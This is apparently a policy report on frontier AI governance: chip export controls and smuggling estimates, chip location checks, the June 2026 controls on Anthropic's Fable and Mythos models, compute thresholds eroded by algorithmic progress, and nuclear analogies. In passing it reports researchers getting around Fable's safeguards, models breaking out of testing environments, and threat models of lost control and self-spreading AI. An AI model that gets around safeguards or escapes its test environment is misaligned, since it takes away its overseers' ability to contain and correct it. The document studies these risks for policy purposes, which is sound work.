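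Few chips reached China at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that both governments were scrutinizing the trade. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China let in only a limited number of H200s and that its market had largely switched to domestic chips. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026), Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. In November the company said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

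Chinese companies that could not import restricted chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as McQue (2026) describes in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. A rule of 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper sees. It also requires licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, though not for most sales to American companies there.

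"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or only about 760 H200s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier for a training run of 10^25 operations, 760 chips would need just over a year to do what 10,000 do in a month. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings.

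The licence still covers moving or reassigning the chip, but whether the owner needs one depends on who uses the chip. Inspectors can count the chips in a data hall in Malaysia, but to find out who is behind the accounts that use them, they need the operator's records and truthful information about who owns each customer.

### How many chips were smuggled

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into the country during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They worked from reported cases and signs of trade in the Chinese market, and had to make assumptions about how much went unreported. Assuming that journalists and prosecutors learn of one shipment in fifty, rather than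 one in five, would make the estimated total ten times larger.

Court cases give firmer numbers, but only lower bounds. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. That December, American prosecutors announced that a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Much larger sums are in dispute. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed is also suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers.

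After the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses a chip sale, it relies mostly on the buyer's paperwork to track the chips. Nuclear inspectors can verify far more where they have access, as they did with Iran's uranium before the June 2025 bombing of its nuclear sites. BIS also has no equivalent of the atmospheric measurements that revealed violations of the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11.

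### Checking where a chip is

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University regards the diversion of AI chips to China as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compares ways to address this by checking that exported chips are where they should be. CSET preferred a "ping-based" system backed by physical inspections.

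In such a system, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds is good evidence that a chip is within about 1,500 km of the server that contacted it. Network congestion can only make a chip appear farther away, so a slow reply is poor evidence that the chip has moved. A chip that does not reply may be in another country, broken or in a warehouse, so an inspector still has to go and check.

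CSET judges that the system would have a feasible but non-trivial cost, would generate leads for investigators and would make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that companies test their own approaches before BIS requires any one of them, that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, and that a certified third party run the servers. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or for what, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass every check even if a Chinese company were renting it.

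The main bill on location verification, the Chip Security Act of May 2025, would make it a condition of exporting advanced chips. CSET was still discussing whether policymakers should pursue verification at all when it published its report. The November rule relies on due diligence by sellers, foundries and data centres instead of location verification.

### Effects on Chinese developers and chipmakers

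Chinese developers have described the controls as a constraint. In 2024 the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, told an interviewer that his difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. The market for rented chips abroad also suggests that the controls constrain Chinese developers, though some customers may have rented those chips because they were cheaper or better.

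DeepSeek reported training V3, released in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with the first export limits. Four years of controls have also given Chinese buyers a strong reason to support domestic chipmakers. Unlike the substitutes for CFCs, Chinese chips undermine the controls, because a company that switches to Huawei can train the same models and American regulators lose their means of controlling it.

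The size of the effect is very uncertain because nobody knows what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014. In 2026 its own import licences also limited H200 deliveries, so Nvidia's low sales that summer do not measure the strength of American controls.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

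On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). That included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

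Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a worldwide shutdown as the directive's net effect, though the letter did not order one. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

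The control point was the user's nationality, which the company could not see. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, instead exempted listed organisations, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. A company knows which organisations hold its accounts, so Mythos could return to some of them almost immediately while Fable stayed offline. As with the tankers, one activity had two rules, and the rule based on visible facts was much easier to apply precisely, although the government had also become more willing to allow access by then.

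Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable resumed the next day. The order had quickly produced a safety measure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

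It is less clear whether the control reduced any danger in the meantime. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but four members of Congress raised a similar question. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether models with published weights had the same capability and remained unrestricted. If so, people could have caused the same harm without the model the government controlled.

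### Whether access is an export

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips, but never so broadly.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items at risk of diversion to military intelligence users in particular countries. The department had never before used section 744.22(b) to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

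The harder legal problem was whether remote access to a model counts as an "export". In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this reasoning seems to cover a hosted model, because the user sends questions and receives answers but never sees the weights. The government could reply that enough answers let a rival distil the model, which makes access nearly as good as having the weights. But people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and the regulations do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

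One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, was still pending when the controls ended, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not go that far. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a statutory agency to review models, with purpose-built emergency powers. Rasser adds that an observer might reasonably suspect animosity, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how it could use the company's models.

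### Hosted models and published weights

Whatever its legal merits, the order worked in practice because the model weights were on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, and every request had to pass through those servers. The company only had to stop serving requests to withdraw the models.

| | Model hosted by its developer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the file | Servers under the developer's control or contract | Any number of private machines |
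| Withdrawal | The developer stops answering requests | Every holder has to delete every copy |
| New safeguard | Applies to all users at once | Applies only where a holder installs it |
| Evidence of misuse | The developer can keep records of requests | Only the holder has records |
| US export rules | Unsettled for remote access | Generally exempt, as published software |

A person who has downloaded the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If Moonshot had received Lutnick's letter about a model it had already published, it could have taken down the download page, but existing copies would have kept working. The same was true of encryption once PGP had spread abroad. Hosted models are more like commercial spyware, because customers of both depend on the vendor.

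Any control on weights therefore has to take effect before they are published. In January 2025 the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe it, would have restricted exports of unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the export category for weights.

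Withdrawal has limits for hosted models too. It does not affect stolen copies or smaller models already distilled from the hosted model's answers. The June order also left Anthropic's American employees free to use both models inside the company, so it would not have addressed a danger from internal use.

### Safety, advantage and a rival's consent

American officials have given safety reasons for these controls. The November rule mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But the January rule also cites the need to maintain the United States' "technological superiority", and its volume limit serves that aim better than it serves safety. China's allowance is half of American sales, so it grows as those sales grow. Like Young's adjustable key, a percentage limits the amount only if someone also sets a total, and the January rule sets none. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip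 sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that H200s went through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. If so, money has also been a motive.

These are also one country's controls, with partial support from allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, which restrict chipmaking equipment. China has not agreed to any controls. Its customs officers have no duty to stop smuggled Nvidia servers, but they might have to seize them under a treaty that China had joined. The smuggling estimates could therefore overstate how much would leak under an agreement. They could also understate it, because a government that cheated on a treaty would have far more resources for hiding chips than a smuggler has.

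The United States has not had to accept any restraint on its own chips in return. It can impose export controls on a rival without the rival's consent, whereas a treaty would need both countries to let outsiders check data centres they regard as strategic. Four years of chip controls provide no evidence about whether either would agree to that.

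## Measurements and models of the compute needed for dangerous capability

If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's data centres, they would still have to decide how much compute is too much. Nuclear inspectors can use the same threshold of 8 kg of plutonium every year, because physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb. Training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute every year, so a limit on the number of training operations goes out of date. How quickly depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which central estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

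### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The name is slightly misleading because better training data also contributes to the fall.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about sixfold a year. They first needed a measure of capability that lasts, because good models soon score close to 100% on any one test. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. Then they related a model's place on the scale to its training compute:

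capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is the number of operations, k is the capability gained for each unit increase in ln(F), and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same family share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year later, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with ln(F) lower by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, which is about one-sixth of the operations.

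The estimate of k is the weak point, because each family has only four models and the three families imply annual gains of 5, 4 and 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. The method also assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs.

On these figures, better methods and data alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, while the frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year. A permanent cap on training compute would therefore slow progress to a little over half its recent pace, or further if the cap also slowed research into methods and data.

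Anson Ho reviewed the wider evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Including their error bars, the published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. One simple check is to compare two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold gain each year.

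*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates of roughly 3 to 4, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed, a narrower definition that leaves out much of what developers have improved.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate. For each of a series of scores on an index of AI ability, MIRI found the model that had reached it with the least compute so far, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, which the title rounds up. Results for single scores ran from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with the highest based on seven months of data. A commenter on the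 full post of the same title argued that the average depended on models such as Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without the two models in question, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The post forecast a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

MIRI measured how fast others catch up with an existing model. Followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, so their figure is a better guide to how soon someone could reach a capability that no model yet has. A limit meant to stop an existing capability from spreading will probably go out of date faster than one meant to prevent a new capability.

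Small projects may also gain less than large ones from algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, where one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25.

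This is mildly good news for regulators, since a hidden project with few chips would fall short of the headline rates. But according to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, a millionth of a run that uses 10^24, so they are weak evidence about a project just below a legal threshold.

### Thresholds in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, sets its threshold at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU threshold but below California's. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 for its reporting rules until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

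Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. Many took considerably fewer. These models fall below California's threshold, though some of them advanced the frontier.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported SB 53 as a starting point and has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient than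 theirs. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

The disclosure covers only "most" models. In a forum exchange the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, could therefore have used more compute. Outsiders cannot settle this, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. Ansari adds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

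Some experts want to raise the European threshold instead. Ansari cites a recommendation to move it from 10^25 to 10^26, because the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. The two proposals conflict because they serve different purposes, and a single number cannot serve both for long. A threshold meant to pick out the few largest models has to rise about fourfold a year at that rate of growth, whereas one meant to catch a fixed dangerous capability has to fall about sixfold a year on the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Two thresholds that started at the same number would be almost 600 times apart after two years.

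### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes C operations today, that a rule covers training runs above T, and that efficiency grows g-fold a year. After t years the capability takes C / g^t operations. The rule stops covering it when this amount has fallen to T, which happens after

t = ln(C / T) / ln(g)

The table sets C to 10^26 and shows two possible thresholds. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 for algorithmic progress, and the table uses both ends of that range.

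| Annual gain in efficiency (g) | Basis | Years until a threshold of 10^24 fails | Years until a threshold of 10^25 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 3 | Low end in Barnett | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | Best guess in Epoch AI | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 | High end in Barnett | 1.1 | 0.6 |

If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls sixfold each year, setting the threshold ten times lower keeps it effective for only 1.3 more years. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, the 8 kg that inspectors look for would shrink to 37 grams in three years, far less than they can measure at a large reprocessing plant.

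The calculation treats C as known, which makes the rule look more effective than it would be. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so regulators would have to guess how much compute a new danger requires. If the true figure were a tenth of their guess, the rule would fail 1.3 years sooner at the sixfold rate, and with a threshold of 10^25 it would have failed from the start.

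The calculation also assumes a steady rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. Since early 2026 it has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. More compute could explain part of the change, and according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the measured capabilities of finished models have not accelerated as much. Multiplying g by seven would therefore be a mistake, but rates from before 2026 may be too low.

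Some of the proposed tools would take longer to deploy than the threshold would last. One is a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to put into enough chips. The total is at least five and a half years, more than twice as long as the 10^24 threshold would last at the sixfold rate.

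### Capability without a larger training run

A training threshold also misses capability that a model gains later. Inference scaling means spending more compute each time the model answers. Besides reasoning for longer, a model can try many times and keep the best attempt. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

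A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Repeated tries help most when a right answer is easy to recognise, as with a program that either runs or crashes, and much less when each check requires a laboratory experiment.

Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough inference. The numbers are illustrative, but such a drop would take a model from the Californian threshold to well below the European one. Neither the European rule nor the revoked American one attaches any duty to inference. But heavy inference uses many chips for as long as it runs, and Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on large clusters, which a treaty would already monitor.

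Ordinary use of a frontier model needs far fewer chips than training it. By Barnett's figures, training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips in a single cluster can run the model. If eight chips can run one copy, the 100,000 that trained a model can run 12,500 copies at once. A government may therefore be able to watch every site that can train such a model but not every site that can run it. Until training finishes, the problem resembles pollution from a few pipes, but once the weights spread it is more like runoff from many farms.

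Distillation reduces the training compute as well. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of the compute. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 operations, which nobody has shown, the distilled model would take 3 × 10^24 operations and fall below both legal thresholds. Controls on access to the strongest models could slow distillation, though.

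Advances in distributed training would also make a rule on large clusters easier to avoid.

Rules on inference could fill part of the gap. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. They work reasonably well when the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, which is the case a treaty would have to deal with.

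### Which losses of control are reversible

Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rates how hard each would be to undo. The plan he has in mind would prohibit training runs above a threshold, gather all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient.

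| Rating | Losses of control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can run and spread without human help |

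All five losses in the bottom row involve knowledge or files that people can copy. Chips are in the middle row because inspectors could in principle find hidden ones, though doing so would be very difficult politically. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they match the earlier argument that a control fails once people can copy what it covers.

The entry on developing a dangerous model may be surprising because a company could delete a model it had never released, but Barnett argues that the company could not prove the deletion to other states. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions, and someone may have taken a copy before inspectors arrived. Chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, could confirm that a state's declared agents were gone by watching their destruction. Because verifiable deletion of a model is an unsolved problem,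 he concludes that states should prevent the training itself.

This conclusion depends on a broad definition of danger. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, if it could substantially help develop another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A government worried only about direct harm would have more time and could tolerate models that he would prohibit. He would answer that a model able to automate AI research could drive algorithmic progress through inference, without another large training run. In that case g would depend on which models exist, and a rule that permitted such models would go out of date faster.

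He also seems optimistic about politics in his top row. The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001, and 25 years later the parties still had none. A government that refuses verification can change its mind, but the delay could outlast several thresholds.

Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows when any of these losses becomes final. He therefore recommends acting early, for instance by tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated, which he considers a small burden compared with a halt. Early action is also a burden if the danger turns out to be small or distant, and his paper does not estimate how large that burden would be.

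### Whether the frontier will stay compute-heavy

The largest developers benefit from better algorithms too. If everyone's training becomes six times more efficient, a company with 100 times more compute than its rivals can still train far stronger models. The formula for the life of a threshold also gives the length of this lead. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a rival with a hundredth of the compute and equally good methods reaches the leader's present capability in 2.6 years, by which time the leader has more capable models.

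*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing threefold a year. These sums include the cost of serving customers and running experiments, so they do not measure the size of any training run, but they show that companies with very efficient methods still want much more compute. McCandlish also calls compute an essential basis for AI research. Methods that work better at large scale would widen the leaders' advantage.

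Nesov applies the argument to particular models in the backslashN exchange. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods cut the requirement by a factor of three, so an equally strong model would still take 10^26. Both the operation count and the savings are guesses. If the requirement kept falling sixfold a year, it would reach the European threshold in another 1.3 years.

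The reply is right about who will have the best models, and it gives governments a good reason to watch the largest developers, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. It is less reassuring about dangers that arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be just as useful to that novice even if a far better model existed elsewhere. A lead of two or three years gives the leading developers and their governments time to prepare defences. That may be enough to fix many software flaws, but producing large stocks of a new vaccine could take longer.

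### Lowering or replacing the threshold

States can lower a threshold as efficiency improves. The AI Act already lets the European Commission change its threshold, though Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for doing so automatically. The speed of adjustment would matter a great deal. Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take effect six months after formal notice, and in that time the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.4 at the sixfold annual rate. The nuclear regime took six years to agree on its Additional Protocol after the discoveries in Iraq, and over that period the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 47,000.

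A lower threshold also covers more developers. If the European threshold fell sixfold a year, it would reach about 4.6 × 10^22 after three years, roughly a seventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. At the speed assumed earlier for training runs, 46 chips could do that much in a month. The rule would then cover universities and small companies as well as a few large developers, and many of them would be training harmless models. Regulators could limit the burden by using a low threshold only for especially risky kinds of training. The revoked American order did this with a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

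Capability tests avoid the problem of a shrinking compute requirement because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how much compute it took to train. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use benchmark results and other evidence to designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. If Barnett's argument about deletion is right, testing a finished model also comes too late.

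Pretraining loss is one possible early measure, because developers can track it during training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry its own safety risks. Kaplan would instead combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building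 their successors.

Governments can also regulate the developer instead of the model. SB 53 does this in part, by placing its heaviest duties on developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Training more efficiently would not exempt a company from a law based on revenue alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal processes and data to check such figures.

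These measures suit a field in which a few large companies reach each new capability first, and they would remain useful if compute thresholds failed. They require inspectors to have access to an organisation's internal work, which is harder to arrange across borders than counting chips. They also do little to stop a small group that trains a model cheaply two years later, or someone who already has a copy of the weights.

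## Comparative studies: would an existing type of regime fit frontier AI?

Inspectors cannot work inside another country's companies without the backing of a treaty and an organisation. Many people who propose these for AI start from nuclear history. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that take this approach in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Her main finding is that the comparison is often useful even where the two technologies differ. But anyone who wants to copy a nuclear institution has to ask whether its instruments would have anything to act on in AI.

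### What researchers use the nuclear analogy for

Hatz searched two databases of journal articles, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combine AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA", then followed up their references. She kept a work if it was mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and made recommendations. She left out works that discuss the nuclear analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and those that propose that existing treaties cover particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

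The works fall into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Many do not propose copying a nuclear institution, and some borrow concepts instead. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals refrain from seeking dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure.

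Others look for mistakes to avoid. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they expect rivals to object to any AI treaty that locks in one country's lead. People with radical ideas also find encouragement in the plan. If governments once seriously discussed an international monopoly on atomic energy, a monopoly on the largest concentrations of compute is at least worth discussing.

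None of these uses depends on fit. For example, a warning from 1946 can be sound even if AI inspectors would have nothing to count. Hatz reports that most works that consider copying the institution itself, as an "IAEA for AI", also stress the model's limitations. Her criteria excluded works that reject the analogy in general terms, so her review does not indicate how common that view is among researchers.

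### The objections and the replies

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues from nuclear history that states act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. That same month, Afina and Lewis (2023) wrote in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The bombing of Hiroshima had provided such evidence for nuclear weapons.

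This objection has weakened since 2023. *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of testing environments. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, also points out that people generally don't want AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easy to build, and this narrow agreement may be enough to negotiate minimum standards. Nuclear institutions, however, formed slowly. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and states signed the NPT 11 years after that.

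Afina and Lewis also argue that the nuclear model fits AI poorly, because a nuclear weapon needs special materials that routine inspections can detect from tiny traces, whereas AI is essentially software. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) develops this point, describing the nuclear regime as in essence an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent for AI, but smugglers move them, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

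The case for a nuclear model focuses on the stage before there is any software to contain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) argues that frontier training depends on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure with very few suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Brundage likewise considers chip supply much easier to monitor, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. That compares chip suppliers with the customers of nuclear suppliers. Belfield's comparison is more even, though it counts makers of nuclear equipment and not sources of uranium.

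Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different stages of a model's life. A finished model is intangible, but developing one takes physical hardware, and Afina and Lewis themselves accept that training can require supercomputers with tremendous processing power. States can therefore control a model's development through chips and data centres. Once the model is a file that can be copied, the objection about software applies in full. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to the public release of a powerful model. Even leading advocates of compute governance, whom Hatz cites, accept this, and add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

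The strength of the reply depends on which model is dangerous. The first model to reach a new capability will probably need an enormous data centre, but later developers may not need one, and someone with a copy of the weights doesn't need a training run. Belfield acknowledges part of this problem, writing that significant algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would make his scenarios "much less motivating".

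The AI Frontiers article adds that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so controls on AI would hinder many more lawful users. Belfield would avoid this by setting the threshold high enough to affect only the five to ten largest companies. But like the European and Californian thresholds, this one would have to fall to keep covering a fixed capability, and it would then reach more and more ordinary users.

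According to the same article, even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is a good reason not to expect a threshold for AI comparable to 8 kg of plutonium, but it does not rule out inspection. Chemical weapons also differ by degree, and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention rely on negotiated thresholds, such as 200 tonnes a year for a plant that makes phosgene.

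Some critics, including Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*, also stress the role of private companies in AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. This objection seems weaker, because chemical companies are private too, and states apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to them through national law.

### An agency and a chip agreement

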